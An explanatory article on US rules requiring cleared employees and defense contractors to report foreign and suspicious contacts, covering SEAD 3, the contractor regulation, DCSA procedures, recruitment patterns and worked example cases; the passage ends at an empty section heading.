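# Reporting of suspicious and foreign contacts by employees

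## What contact reporting is for and who takes part

Contact reporting means that people who handle secrets tell their employer about certain dealings with outsiders, such as a foreign partner, a stranger who asks oddly precise questions, or a recruiter whose offer seems implausible. In the United States, everyone who holds a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, must do this. Companies that employ such people must report suspicious contacts to the government. Security officials want to learn of a foreign intelligence service's interest in someone before it causes harm.

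In an invented case, an engineer at a company that builds radar parts for the US Navy gets a message from a consulting firm offering $400 for a short paper on trends in commercial radar, using only public sources. She writes it and the firm pays her. The firm's client then wants a paper on how shipbuilders choose their suppliers, and she writes that too. The third request is for a paper on problems in the Navy's current program, and the firm lets her know that it will no longer pay for published material. Nobody has mentioned a foreign government. After which of these messages should she have told someone, and whom?

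### How a recruitment proceeds

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article by Burkett in the CIA's journal, lists the six steps in the agency's standard account of how its officers recruit agents. Officers spot a person who might have useful access, assess that access and the person's motives, develop a relationship, recruit the person, train and handle the new agent, and finally pass the agent to a colleague or break off contact.

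Officers rely heavily on small favors in the development stage. An officer helps with a visa or gives advice on a minor problem, and the other person feels obliged to return the kindness. The officer then asks for something trivial that is not public, classically the office's internal telephone directory. The directory has little value, but someone who has handed it over has started to cooperate, and people like their next act to be consistent with their last. Burkett notes that none of this requires blackmail, and that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are resentful and do the minimum. An employee who waits for a threat before becoming suspicious may therefore wait too long.

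Money is also a motive. Burkett cites a Defense Department study in which 74 percent of the American spies exposed in the 1980s claimed to have spied for money, compared with 47 percent of those active in the previous three decades. But payment is often only the start of the relationship. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make a single sale for $50,000. The KGB officer Victor Cherkashin later said that he paid Ames, made no threats, and talked about keeping him safe. Ames then wrote a list of nearly every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union, and went on spying for nine years.

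Burkett describes how Americans recruit foreigners. Other services may work differently, but Western agencies report that similar methods are used against their own people. In June 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin on Chinese military intelligence. According to Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, officers posing as consultants or headhunters advertise for analysts on ordinary job sites and rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information. Candidates write a trial report on a topic such as the Indo-Pacific region and may have an online interview. The recruiter then says the "client" needs more privileged material and moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging application. Writers earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account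 of someone they have never met. Beijing has repeatedly rejected such accusations as "pure fabrication", according to Daily Maverick's *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

A week after the bulletin appeared, US authorities seized the web domains of 13 consulting companies that they call fake. The Justice Department alleges that the operators began setting up such sites in November 2023, paid relatively large sums for research reports, and then pressed the writers for "insider" information. This alleged method matches the invented case at almost every step. The operators deny that any foreign government was involved.

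Older guidance for contractors on contact reporting, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps on file, said that recruitment approaches almost never come out of the blue, because an intelligence service plans them and studies the target first. Online job advertisements reverse that order, since targets now come forward themselves and supply their own résumés. Finding targets this way takes almost no effort, so a service can write to a great many people, and a first message is correspondingly weak evidence of anything. The guidance also said that by the time anyone asks for secrets, the target probably senses that something is wrong. That may well still hold, but by the time the engineer becomes suspicious, she has already been paid twice.

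### Why an early report is cheap

If the engineer had gone to her company's security office after the first message, she could have reported a name, an address, a date and a description of the work on offer. That is nearly everything the government wants to know about an approach, and none of it would have counted against her. After the third request, she also has to explain outside work she may not have declared, payments from strangers, and two papers that may contain more than public information. If anything from the Navy program slipped into them, she may be describing a crime. The Five Eyes bulletin mentions prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked clearances among people who went along with such offers.

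When officials decide whether someone with foreign connections may keep a clearance, one mitigating condition they can weigh is that the person promptly complied with the rules on reporting contacts, requests or threats from abroad. The U.S. Army reproduces that condition on its clearance-appeals page, and Tully Legal's *Understanding Guideline B Foreign Influence* attributes it to the guidelines now in force. Failing to report can cost a person the clearance even if nothing else went wrong. Reporting does not give immunity, though, because a mitigating condition is only something an official may weigh, and the longer an employee waits, the harder it is to claim the report was prompt.

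A report is valuable to the government mostly for what it can add to other reports. One engineer's report of a vague consulting offer reveals little, but if engineers at six companies that all make the same component report the same offer, counterintelligence officers can infer what somebody is after. According to FISWG, a Florida working group on industrial security, the Defense Department values contractors' reports because they help it understand collectors' methods and targets and warn industry. A report can therefore be worth making even if the employee is unsure or wrong.

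### Who reports to whom

*Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a set of briefing slides from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that after several espionage cases, co-workers said they had noticed odd behavior but did not know how or to whom to report it.

SEAD 3 is the directive that lists what clearance holders must report. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent (2017), applied it to everyone with access to classified information and to people in certain other sensitive posts. It covers contractors, consultants and grant recipients as well as civil servants, but not the President, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices. Civil servants report to the agency that sponsors their clearance.

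The engineer works for a *cleared contractor*, a private company that the government has approved to handle classified information. To get this approval, a company needs a government agency or a contractor already in the program to sponsor it for a particular piece of work. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) puts the number of cleared entities under the department's oversight at about 12,500, counting branches and subsidiaries. Participants range from one-person firms to some of the largest companies in the country.

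Every cleared contractor must appoint a *facility security officer* (FSO), who runs its security program and takes reports from staff. *Procedures*, a regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), also requires a senior manager who remains accountable for security and an official in charge of detecting threats from the company's own people. One person may hold all three posts, and in a very small firm there may be nobody else to fill them. The person who takes an employee's report of a suspicious contact may therefore also be responsible for judging whether that employee is a threat.

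The FSO sends a *suspicious contact report* (SCR) to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA oversees most cleared contractors, acting for the Defense Department and, when the department last set out the arrangement in 2020, for 33 other agencies. It also inspects contractors, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, carried out by just over 470 staff. If the facts point to actual, probable or possible espionage, the contractor must also write to the nearest field office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and send DCSA a copy. The contractor may telephone the FBI first, but under eCFR's *Reporting requirements* must follow up in writing however the FBI responds to the call.

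Federal agencies run hotlines where employees who distrust their company's own channel can report security problems without fear of reprisal. Contractors must tell their staff about these hotlines, although the regulation encourages people to use the company's channel.

### Three kinds of report

American rules call for three different kinds of report, and the official vocabulary does a poor job of keeping them apart.

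An *approach report* is about what someone else did, such as requesting restricted drawings or making a job offer and then asking questions that stray from the job. It also covers *elicitation*, which means drawing out information through seemingly innocent conversation. The other person's nationality is irrelevant. The contractor regulation covers efforts "by any individual, regardless of nationality", which is sensible because a recruiter for a foreign service may be an American or may claim to be one. The engineer should report her client even if he says he is a retired officer in Ohio.

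In a *relationship disclosure*, an employee reports their own foreign ties, such as a friend, a partner or, for some clearance holders, a roommate. The disclosure implies no suspicion of anyone. An engineer who falls in love with a Portuguese architect would make one, and it should be as routine as reporting a change of address.

A *co-worker report* is about a colleague's worrying conduct, such as unexplained wealth, heavy drinking or a refusal to follow security rules. The Ames case shows why the other two kinds are not enough. No target could have reported an approach at the embassy in 1985, because Ames made it himself. By Burkett's account, people around him could see a house bought for more than $500,000 in cash and the $40,000 Jaguar he drove to work, though his salary was below $70,000.

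A single acquaintance can require more than one report. If the engineer makes a close friend abroad, she must file a relationship disclosure. If that friend starts asking about radar a year later, she must also file an approach report, because the earlier disclosure does not cover it.

The wording of the rules can be confusing. SEAD 3's heading "Reportable Actions by Others" covers only the conduct of other clearance holders, though a newcomer would naturally expect it to include recruiters. Attempts to elicit secrets are in a different list, alongside the employee's own arrests, bankruptcies and treatment for alcohol or drugs. *Reporting the Threat*, an old leaflet from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, had separate headings for foreign influence and suspicious contacts. But its foreign influence section mixed things done to employees, such as break-ins to travelers' hotel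 rooms, with things employees had concealed, such as unreported marriages to foreigners.

Confusing one kind of report with another does damage. An employee who thinks of an approach report as a confession will keep quiet. An FSO who files it as "adverse information", the regulation's term for facts that count against a clearance holder, penalizes someone for doing the right thing. Staff who equate foreign with suspicious may report a colleague for having a Chinese mother-in-law but not an American consultant who is making a suspicious approach. The standard of evidence also differs, because contractors may not report adverse information based on rumor or innuendo but must report any contact that merely suggests a foreign service is targeting an employee. Applying the stricter standard to approaches prevents early reports, while applying the looser one to colleagues puts office gossip in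 government files. Even people who distinguish the kinds correctly face overlapping requirements from SEAD 3, the clearance questionnaire and their own agency. ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for clearance holders, describes the results as frustration and sometimes allegations of non-compliance.

### How the rules came about

Around 1990, an estimated 21 US agencies each set their own security requirements for contractors, and two agencies might demand different safes for the same kind of document. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in April 1990, and an executive order later created a single industrial security program. Its rulebook, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), required contractors to report suspicious contacts in much the same terms as today, as the Defense Security Service's *Reporting Suspicious Contacts* shows. SEAD 3, signed in December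 2016 and in force from 12 June 2017, gave all clearance holders one common list of what to report. Much of the list repeated questions from the clearance questionnaire, but people now had to report events as they happened instead of waiting for their next reinvestigation. The Defense Department then turned the manual from a policy document into a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, and wrote SEAD 3 into it. According to DCSA (2022), the regulation took effect on 24 February 2021, contractors had six months to comply, and inspectors began checking the SEAD 3 part in March 2022.

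### What remains in question

Even with written reporting duties, somebody has to decide whether they cover a gym acquaintance from Brazil or a talkative stranger at a trade fair, and Britain and Australia have each drawn that line in their own way. It is also unclear how far contractors' reports show what foreign intelligence services want, and how far they show only which employees bother to report. That depends on why people report or keep silent, and on whether an employer can build a reporting channel that does not punish them for using it. Similar questions arise outside classified work. American universities already ask scientists to disclose foreign ties, and some foreign-born researchers feel the effects. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, hold secrets that foreign governments would like to have and employ many people from abroad. A reporting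 duty there could protect a good deal, but it could also drive away some of the staff it is meant to protect.

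## Foreign contacts that US clearance holders must report

What cleared employees must report depends on the clearance they hold, not the documents they are handling, according to DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule*, a page of guidance for contractors. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who spends a year on a Secret project must still report everything that Top Secret holders report. Contractor staff whose clearance applications are still in process must report too, but their spouses do not have to. SEAD 3 also covers people in "sensitive positions", jobs in which someone could seriously harm national security without seeing classified information. The contractor rules don't cover these positions, so a contractor's employee in one has to ask the government customer what to report.

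The Security Executive Agent defined a foreign national as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States. A Canadian who has lived in Boston on a green card since infancy is therefore a foreign national, while a dual French and American citizen whose whole family lives in Paris is not. The definition is easy to apply, but because it is based on legal status, it is a poor guide to who might come under pressure from a foreign government.

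### The two contact rules

SEAD 3 has two rules on unofficial foreign contacts, and both bind every clearance holder.

Under the intelligence-contact rule, clearance holders must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. That term covers states, other organizations and individuals, including international terrorists, that gather intelligence on the United States, obstruct its intelligence work, try to influence its policy or disrupt its systems. A single meeting is enough, as Jones points out in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, and there is no exception for casual contact. The report should give the service involved, the names and dates, what happened and whether more contact is likely. The word "suspected" makes the rule hard to apply, because intelligence officers seldom identify themselves and the directive sets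 no standard for how strong a suspicion has to be.

Under the relationship rule, clearance holders must report two kinds of contact with foreign nationals. The first is a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact". The second is "any contact with a foreign national that involves the exchange of personal information".

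Only the closeness test requires contact to be "continuing". Read literally, the personal-information test would require a clearance holder on vacation to report giving a home address to a hotel clerk in Lisbon, but the directive also exempts "limited or casual public contact". The same rules apply whether people meet in person, write letters or talk online. After the initial report, clearance holders need to report again only when the nature of the contact changes significantly.

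SEAD 3 sets no deadline in days for reporting these contacts. Clearance holders must report a planned involvement before it begins, or otherwise as soon as possible afterward. Many clearance blogs repeat a five-business-day limit, which Jones traces to the directive's rules on changed travel plans. Those rules don't cover personal contacts.

### How DCSA narrowed "personal information"

The directive never defines personal information, as ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) complained. DCSA supplied a definition for cleared contractors in August 2021, in Industrial Security Letter 2021-02. Exum and McEllen, in *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, a set of training slides from 2024, list the letter's three conditions. An exchange is reportable only if all of them hold:

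- The clearance holder knows the foreign national's name and nationality, or learns them later.
- The clearance holder has given out information that the public could not reasonably be expected to find, and that the holder would not willingly make public.
- The contact recurs, or the clearance holder expects it to.

The third condition restores the idea of a continuing contact, which the directive had left out of this test. DCSA's web guidance also excludes information that a customer would ordinarily provide in a lawful purchase, such as details given to a hotel clerk. It excludes work information that an employee shares on the employer's behalf, and conversation that is "personable, not personal".

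Jones illustrates the conditions with an engineer on loan from a partner nation who works on a joint program. Her American colleague knows her name and citizenship and sees her every week. He must report the contact if he has told her his home address or where his children go to school, but not if he has told her only his role and his opinion of a subsystem.

This definition applies only to contractors under DCSA. Jones notes that the State Department copied the directive's wording into its own manual, then added that an exchange of personal information is not enough by itself to require a report. An engineer at a defense firm must therefore report a friendship that a diplomat need not. SEAD 3 does not clearly authorize this difference, since it lets agencies add requirements but allows departures only for operational and mission needs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence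 nevertheless accepted variation from the start. Its *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*, from May 2017, told officials that reporting thresholds would differ from agency to agency.

The 2021 letter has modest legal weight. DCSA lists it among the letters in effect, but the agency's May 2026 letter on insider threats, *Industrial Security Letter 2026-01* (2026), includes a notice that its contents lack the force of law and only clarify existing requirements. If the same is true of the 2021 letter, DCSA's interpretation supports an employee who relies on the narrow definition, but the directive's broader wording remains in force. That wording does not seem to have changed, since Jones's guide, published in July 2026, still treats the 2017 directive as current. The guide dates the letter's latest revision to May 2024.

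### What depends on the level of clearance

Besides the two contact rules, SEAD 3 has separate lists of what Secret and Top Secret clearance holders must report. The "L" and "Q" clearances, used for nuclear work, correspond to Secret and Top Secret, respectively. The table covers the items that concern other people or foreign ties.

| What the clearance holder must report | Secret and "L" | Top Secret and "Q" |
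|---|---|---|
| Contact with a suspected foreign intelligence entity | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign nationals who meet the closeness or personal-information test | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts to obtain classified information by elicitation, blackmail or enticement | Yes | Yes |
| Journalists and others in the media who seek classified information | Yes | Yes |
| Applying for foreign citizenship, or holding a foreign passport for travel | Yes | Yes |
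| Marriage, or a cohabitant, of any nationality | No | Yes |
| A foreign roommate for more than 30 days | No | Yes |
| Foreign business, bank accounts or property | No | Yes |
| Voting in a foreign election, or adopting a child who is not a US citizen | No | Yes |

SEAD 3 defines media broadly, as any person or organization mainly engaged in collecting, producing or disseminating information to the public in any form, so a full-time blogger probably counts. The clearance holder must report the media contact even after refusing to answer, but a press officer doing official work is exempt.

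The tiers also differ less than the table suggests. A Secret holder who marries a German has no duty to report the marriage itself, but the spouse plainly meets the closeness test for reporting foreign contacts. The Top Secret list mainly adds American spouses and partners, along with foreign ties that involve money or paperwork more than affection. Agencies and programs may also ask for more than the directive does, and Jones says many require Secret holders to report a foreign spouse anyway.

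### The clearance questionnaire uses different words

Applicants for a clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks about foreign nationals with whom they have had "close and/or continuing contact" in the past seven years. According to ClearanceJobs, the question covers anyone to whom the applicant, or the applicant's spouse or partner, is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation".

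SEAD 3 does not mention influence or common interests. Suppose the radar engineer has played correspondence chess with a Norwegian for three years, and they discuss nothing but chess. A careful applicant would list him on the form because chess is a common interest. SEAD 3 does not require her to report him unless they become closer friends or she starts telling him about her private life. Her husband's close friend in Norway could also belong on the form, but SEAD 3 would cover him only if she had a reportable relationship with him herself.

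Even a complete questionnaire does not cover later changes. A clearance holder who listed a Norwegian as a chess partner in 2023 must disclose the new relationship if the two become lovers in 2026.

The form is due to be replaced. According to the National Archives' *May 1 2024 NISPPAC Meeting Report* (2024), an ODNI official told the advisory committee on industrial security in May 2024 that the White House budget office had approved a single electronic Personnel Vetting Questionnaire to replace several separate data collections. DCSA was already working on the questionnaire.

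### Five people and DCSA's exercise

To help employees apply the contact rules, DCSA published an exercise of nine questions. Exum and McEllen reproduce it with eight numbered questions, although the note beneath still counts nine. The questions ask in turn about:

- contact with a suspected intelligence entity
- marriage
- cohabitation
- adoption
- US citizenship
- a close continuing relationship
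- the three conditions on personal information
- foreign roommates

Each answer of yes, no or "I don't know" leads to another question, a report, a talk with the facility security officer (FSO) or a decision that no report is required. For example, an engineer with a Secret clearance might apply these questions to five people.

A clearance holder swaps business cards with an antenna designer from Seoul at a conference. Nothing on her card is private and she does not expect to meet him again, so she has nothing to report. ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees* also says that clearance holders need not ask about a person's citizenship at public events unless the contact becomes close and continuing. If he later writes to her with pointed questions about her project, she should tell her security office.

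A clearance holder might play online games with the same man most evenings for a year and tell him all about her divorce. What she tells him is private even if the divorce is in public court records, and the contact recurs. If she knows that he is called Tomasz and is Polish, she must report him, because the contact meets the personal-information test and probably the closeness test as well. If she knows only his screen name, neither test applies, because both depend on a known foreign national. She then need not report him unless she comes to suspect that he works for an intelligence service. The rule can therefore miss an intelligence officer, who would have good reason to conceal his identity.

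The exercise tells everyone to report having shared a home with a foreign national for more than 30 days, but SEAD 3 lists that item only for Top Secret. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, which matches each item to the relevant part of the 2021 letter, marks foreign roommates "no" for Secret and "yes" for Top Secret. The exercise is therefore wrong to apply the rule to everyone, and a note under it says that it does not replace the directive or the letter. ODNI made a similar mistake in 2017, when it told employees to report foreign roommates "as cohabitants". The directive defines a cohabitant as someone with whom a person shares a home and a bond of affection or commitment, and it gives a roommate as an example of someone who is not a cohabitant.

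The engineer holds a Secret clearance, so she does not have to report someone merely for being her roommate. She may well have to report this roommate, though, because after two months of living together the roommate probably knows things about her that she would not make public, and that meets the personal-information test.

A clearance holder's neighbor, a US citizen born in Ohio, asks her how far the Navy's new classified radar can see. She has no reason to connect him with a foreign intelligence service. When she answers yes to the citizenship question, the exercise tells her not to report "this contact or relationship". That is correct for disclosing a relationship, but she still has to report the question if it was an attempt to get classified information rather than idle curiosity that a public brochure would satisfy. DCSA's web guidance lists anyone who tries to get unauthorized access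 to classified information as a reportable contact, whatever the person's nationality. SEAD 3's item on elicitation has no nationality condition, and the desktop aid, which again follows the 2021 letter, marks it "yes" for both tiers. If she is unsure, the FSO can help her decide.

A recruiter with an American-sounding name and a website offers a clearance holder $400 for a paper, and she cannot tell where he is from. The first question in the exercise is whether she knows or suspects that he is associated with a foreign intelligence entity. Honest employees could answer either "I don't know" or "no". She goes straight to the FSO if she answers "I don't know", but "no" leads through the remaining questions without a report, since she knows of no foreign nationality and has no personal tie to him.

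SEAD 3's elicitation item covers only classified information and other information that the law forbids people to disclose, so it does not apply to a request for a paper based on public sources. The separate contractor rule on suspicious contacts has a lower threshold and is the better guide for the first two papers.

The gaming friend and the recruiter show the same weakness in DCSA's exercise for sorting out relationships. It works fairly well when an employee knows who the other person is, but people who want secrets often hide who they are.

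### What happens to people who do not report

Under SEAD 3, clearance holders who fail to report can face administrative action, up to and including loss of the clearance. The directive sets no fines or prison terms, but revocation usually means losing a job that requires a clearance. Each agency decides its own discipline, and ODNI told agencies in 2017 that the threshold for punishing a failure to report would also vary. A diplomat and a contractor who fail to report the same relationship may therefore be treated differently, even under the same rule.

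The guidelines for deciding who may hold a clearance list failure to report a foreign association, when a rule required it, as a separate ground for refusal. A person can therefore be refused a clearance for not reporting a harmless friendship.

Jones describes a case that the Defense Department's clearance appeal board decided in September 2024. In 2018 a man reported a relationship to his employer, a defense contractor in California, and that December he ended it on the advice of an FBI agent. He later flew across the country to see the woman again and resumed the relationship, but did not tell his new employer in Virginia. The board upheld the refusal of his clearance. It held that his reports in California did not inform the Virginia company, and that "the FBI was not his employer". Resuming the relationship was "inarguably" a significant change, so he had to report it again. The decision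 is hard on someone who had told both his company and the FBI, but it follows from how the system works, since the new company's FSO had no other way to learn that the relationship had resumed.

The same penalties apply to people who fail to make co-worker reports. ODNI's employee guidance includes a question from someone who suspects a colleague of using drugs but does not want to get involved, and who asks what happens if they say nothing. ODNI replies that the person should report it and explains what would happen to the colleague, but does not say what happens if the person stays silent.

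### Whether trivial disclosures bury the important ones

Critics object that rules this broad produce large numbers of reports about harmless people, and that the few that matter get lost among them. In 2019, ClearanceJobs pointed to intelligence agencies whose forms require staff to report even passive social media connections with foreigners, and called this "arguably overkill but at least a clear requirement". Rules that depend on judgment reduce the paperwork, but they leave employees guessing about what to report and give them an excuse for not reporting.

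Part of the government's reply is in the directive, which exempts casual public contacts and requires updates only after a significant change. It also requires agencies to analyze the reports, pass on those that raise a real concern, and automate reporting as far as practicable. DCSA's 2021 letter also removed one-time exchanges from the personal-information test.

ODNI gave agencies no extra money for this work and told them to budget for it themselves. To help contractors' security officers who faced "potentially excessive" travel reporting, DCSA built a tool that lets them submit many employees' private trips in one file. The tool reduces typing for the sender but not the amount the recipient has to read.

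Official advice to employees adds to the volume of reports. The State Department tells staff to report when unsure, and Jones agrees, because an unnecessary report requires only a form and a conversation from the employee. This is sensible advice for an individual, but the receiving office's workload grows with every employee who follows it.

The objection is stronger against relationship disclosures than against approach reports. Every approach report records somebody's apparent interest in secrets, and even a weak report can match another. Most relationship disclosures record friendships and marriages in which nobody has shown such interest. They are mainly useful later, if the friend or spouse begins to ask questions and the security office can see how long the two have known each other.

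Neither side offers figures. ODNI said in 2017 that its assessment program would gather metrics on how SEAD 3 worked, but the public guidance does not give the share of disclosures that led to anything. The State Department dropped the personal-information test, so its results could be compared with those of DCSA's contractors, who still use it. If the test has helped the contractors catch threats that the State Department missed, the extra reports may be justified, but neither DCSA nor the State Department appears to have published the evidence.

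## Suspicious contacts that US defense contractors must report

The contractor rule that can reach the radar engineer's first two papers is in 32 CFR 117.8, the reporting section of the contractor regulation. It requires cleared contractors to report suspicious contacts with employees who hold clearances. The eCFR text covers:

- efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to gain illegal or unauthorized access to classified information
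- efforts by anyone, again "regardless of nationality", to elicit information from a cleared employee
- any contact that suggests another country's intelligence service may be trying to exploit the employee
- efforts to get into the company's cleared facility illegally or without authorization, by any means

The elicitation item refers to "information", not "classified information", so read literally it would cover a salesman who coaxes the purchasing manager's name out of a cleared receptionist. The reporting section does not define elicitation, so companies have to use its ordinary meaning of drawing something out of a person who did not set out to give it. The item on foreign intelligence services also has a low threshold, since a contact need only suggest an attempt, whether or not the employee replied. The engineer's consulting offer follows the pattern in the Five Eyes bulletin, so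 even the first message arguably qualifies. By the second, a company would struggle to justify not reporting the contact.

The earlier definition that the Defense Security Service gave contractors included attempts to compromise a cleared employee and all contacts with known or suspected intelligence officers, but did not mention elicitation. The current regulation omits contacts with intelligence officers, which SEAD 3 covers. DCSA's *Personal Contact*, a leaflet for contractors' staff, still uses most of the older wording and adds an instruction to report any suspected elicitation, so an employee who follows it will rarely make a reporting mistake.

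A more serious weakness is that the rule on contacts covers only cleared employees. The leaflet lists human resources staff, salespeople and janitors among likely targets, and many of them have no clearance. FISWG's *Suspicious Contacts* "highly" recommends, but does not require, that uncleared staff report too, because they may handle export-controlled technology and because an intelligence officer may use them to reach cleared colleagues. This gap matters more now that résumés, which usually go to human resources, are the most common method in contractors' reports, at 28 percent according to DCSA (2026).

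### Neighboring reports in the same rule

An FSO could easily confuse a suspicious contact with several other events that the same section covers. The table assumes a contractor under DCSA.

| What happened | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious contact | The employee tells the FSO, and the contractor reports | DCSA | No number of days; DCSA tells staff to report immediately |
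| Adverse information about a cleared employee | The contractor | DCSA, with a copy to the government site if the employee works at one | No number of days |
| Actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion at a company location | The contractor | The nearest FBI field office, in writing, with a copy to DCSA | Promptly |
| Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | The contractor | DCSA, and the head of the government facility if the company is located on one | Inquiry immediately, first report promptly if the inquiry confirms the loss, final report after the investigation |
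| Cyber incident on an approved classified system | The cleared defense contractor | DCSA | Immediately |
| Cyber incident on an unclassified system | The cleared defense contractor | Whoever the contract names | As the contract requires |

A contractor may have to report the loss of classified information even if nobody was trying to steal it. For an incident on a classified system, the contractor must describe the attackers' technique, supply a sample of any malicious software it has isolated, and summarize the defense information at risk.

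Suspicious contacts are harder to distinguish from possible espionage, and the regulation offers no test for doing so. Most people would call a foreign service's attempt to recruit an engineer possible espionage. An FSO in doubt loses little by also writing to the FBI, since DCSA gets a copy anyway. An FSO who sends only an SCR relies on DCSA to alert the FBI.

One event can also call for several reports. Suppose a visiting customer has lunch with an engineer in the company canteen, flatters her, and gets her to mention the classified range of a radar. The company must report the customer's questions as a suspicious contact and immediately start an inquiry into the disclosure. If the lunch looks like espionage, the company must write to the FBI. The engineer's slip may also be adverse information, which the company must report even if she has resigned. The final report on the loss must give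 her full name, her Social Security number and any earlier losses for which she was responsible.

### From the employee to DCSA and back

Suppose the engineer forwards the $400 offer to her FSO on the afternoon it arrives. In its guidance, FISWG asks who made contact, what they wanted, when, where both people were, and why the sender chose her. The reason she was chosen is the most useful detail and the hardest to establish. The sender may have found her through a particular contract, the company's website or a third party who recommended her. FISWG also wants the original messages, since a summary would leave out the sender's exact address and wording.

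The FSO then decides whether the offer meets the definition. The regulation gives the FSO no deadline in days and no required wording, but the company must report the message if it suggests that a foreign service is targeting the engineer. In its leaflet, DCSA tells companies to send the report to their DCSA counterintelligence special agent, using encryption or DOD SAFE, the department's file-transfer service. Employees may also report directly to DCSA's counterintelligence representative, which may be better in a tiny firm where the FSO is also the engineer's boss.

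The special agent passes the report to analysts. According to a 2022 issue of DCSA's magazine, *Gatekeeper*, counterintelligence and cyber analysts use industry's reports to identify the foreign entity, its affiliations, how it made contact and what method it used. In an example from FISWG, an employee at a cleared company received an "urgent requirement" for military-grade technology from someone whose firm's name did not match the email address. The employee could see the mismatch, but analysts also found that the address belonged to a second foreign company with a history of fraud involving end-user certificates, the documents in which buyers declare who will use the goods.

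DCSA uses the results to write intelligence reports for other agencies and a yearly report on trends for industry. It also refers cases to other agencies, which can then investigate or "disrupt, neutralize and exploit" the foreign effort. In 2022 DCSA had liaison officers at the FBI, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and other agencies. The engineer might therefore get a call from a federal agent who wants to know more about the consulting firm, but she will probably hear nothing.

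DCSA offers contractors plenty of general feedback through threat briefings, monthly unclassified webinars, classified video conferences and advisory visits. It also compares their internet-facing systems with known foreign attack patterns and sends them its assessments. Contractors get less feedback on individual reports, except when they forward a suspicious email. A DCSA tool then analyzes the attachment in real time and returns the result. The reporting section does not require DCSA to say what became of a report about a conversation or a job offer.

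DCSA has also left gaps in its general feedback, publishing no trends report for about two years after the 2020 edition. It blamed difficulties with reporting and analysis during the pandemic. Andrew Lochli, who then ran its counterintelligence and insider threat work, said the directorate needed more agents, analysts and cyber staff in the field to meet demand. Because DCSA does not thank employees or follow up on their reports, an FSO may have to do both to keep them reporting.

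### Four hard cases

Under FISWG's guidance, staff at a cleared contractor should report a foreign national's résumé if the job advertisement required US citizenship or a security clearance, but not if the job is abroad and has no such requirement. They should also report a foreign student who writes unprompted to ask for an internship on a classified or restricted project.

The advice on résumés goes further than the regulation's wording. Applying openly for a job is not an illegal attempt to get secrets, and plenty of applicants do not read advertisements closely. The argument for reporting is that DCSA may already have ten similar résumés from the same laboratory. This is reasonable if the student's research closely matches the restricted work, or if technical questions follow. FISWG describes a man, apparently posing as an aerodynamics student, who asked a defense company's employee for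 what amounted to classified information about drones and, in the same letter or at about the same time, asked about an internship. But the regulation does not clearly require a report when a résumé is merely foreign and misdirected. FISWG's test is also too narrow in one respect, because it depends on the applicant being foreign and would miss a spy with a false American résumé.

Someone might use the "Contact Us" form on a company's website to ask for the price of a radar component. A DCSA booklet describes such forms as a common route for people trying to acquire controlled technology. It tells staff to check whether the customer or address resembles one on the Commerce Department's lists of restricted buyers.

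The regulation applies poorly to a request for the price of a radar part. The request may go to a sales clerk without a clearance, a radar part is not in itself classified information, and asking for a price is not elicitation. An ordinary order for a catalog part, from a buyer who explains what it is for, needs no report. The company should report a buyer who hides the end user, or who asks for drawings and test results under the pretext of seeking a quotation. Even then, the regulation covers the request only because it suggests foreign intelligence interest, and only if the company interprets "contact" with an employee broadly.

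Harmless requests are still worth logging. In another of FISWG's cases, a foreign firm cultivated an employee over several months by asking him to help obtain components that were not export-controlled. It later asked for export-controlled items as well and gave his contact details to several of its departments, which flooded him with requests. Within a month the firm had moved on to a second employee. An FSO with a record of both employees' contacts would quickly have seen the whole pattern, which neither employee could have seen alone.

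A **port scan** tries the numbered entry points on a computer to find out which ones respond. Public servers receive scans constantly, mostly from automated programs that try every address they can find. If contractors reported them all, the reports would be worthless. *Reporting the Threat*, an older leaflet that DCSA issued with the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, lists only one kind of scan, "pre-intrusion aggressive port scanning". But a company often can't identify such a scan until after the intrusion.

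A network scan involves no contact with an employee, so the case for reporting it depends on the item about unauthorized access to the cleared facility "by any means". It is debatable whether a facility includes its unclassified network, although the leaflet tells contractors to report activity on unclassified systems if it otherwise meets the threshold. The paragraph on cyber incidents does little to settle this, since its immediate deadline applies to approved classified systems. A sensible company would ignore background scanning but report a scan that concentrates on its own machines for days, or one that comes just before a wave of deceptive emails to its radar team. DCSA can compare those scans with attack patterns it already knows.

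A man at a trade show stops at a company's booth, draws the anti-drone weapon on display in a notebook, and asks about the radio source, the component that generates the weapon's signal. Although drawing the weapon is legal and the company's staff are there to answer questions, DCSA's *Targeting During Conferences, Conventions, and Tradeshows* (2021) lists excessive sketches and photography as warning signs, especially where photography is prohibited.

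The question about the radio source matters more than the drawing. If the man asked a cleared employee in order to learn something the company does not tell the public, the question falls within the elicitation item, even if the staff do not know his nationality. A question that the brochure answers would not justify a report on its own. DCSA's *Personal Contact* leaflet tells staff to inform the FSO whenever they have to say no. The FSO should then ask everyone who worked at the booth whether he questioned them too, because DCSA's list of signs also includes visitors who come back to question different employees.

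### Rumor and the defamation rule

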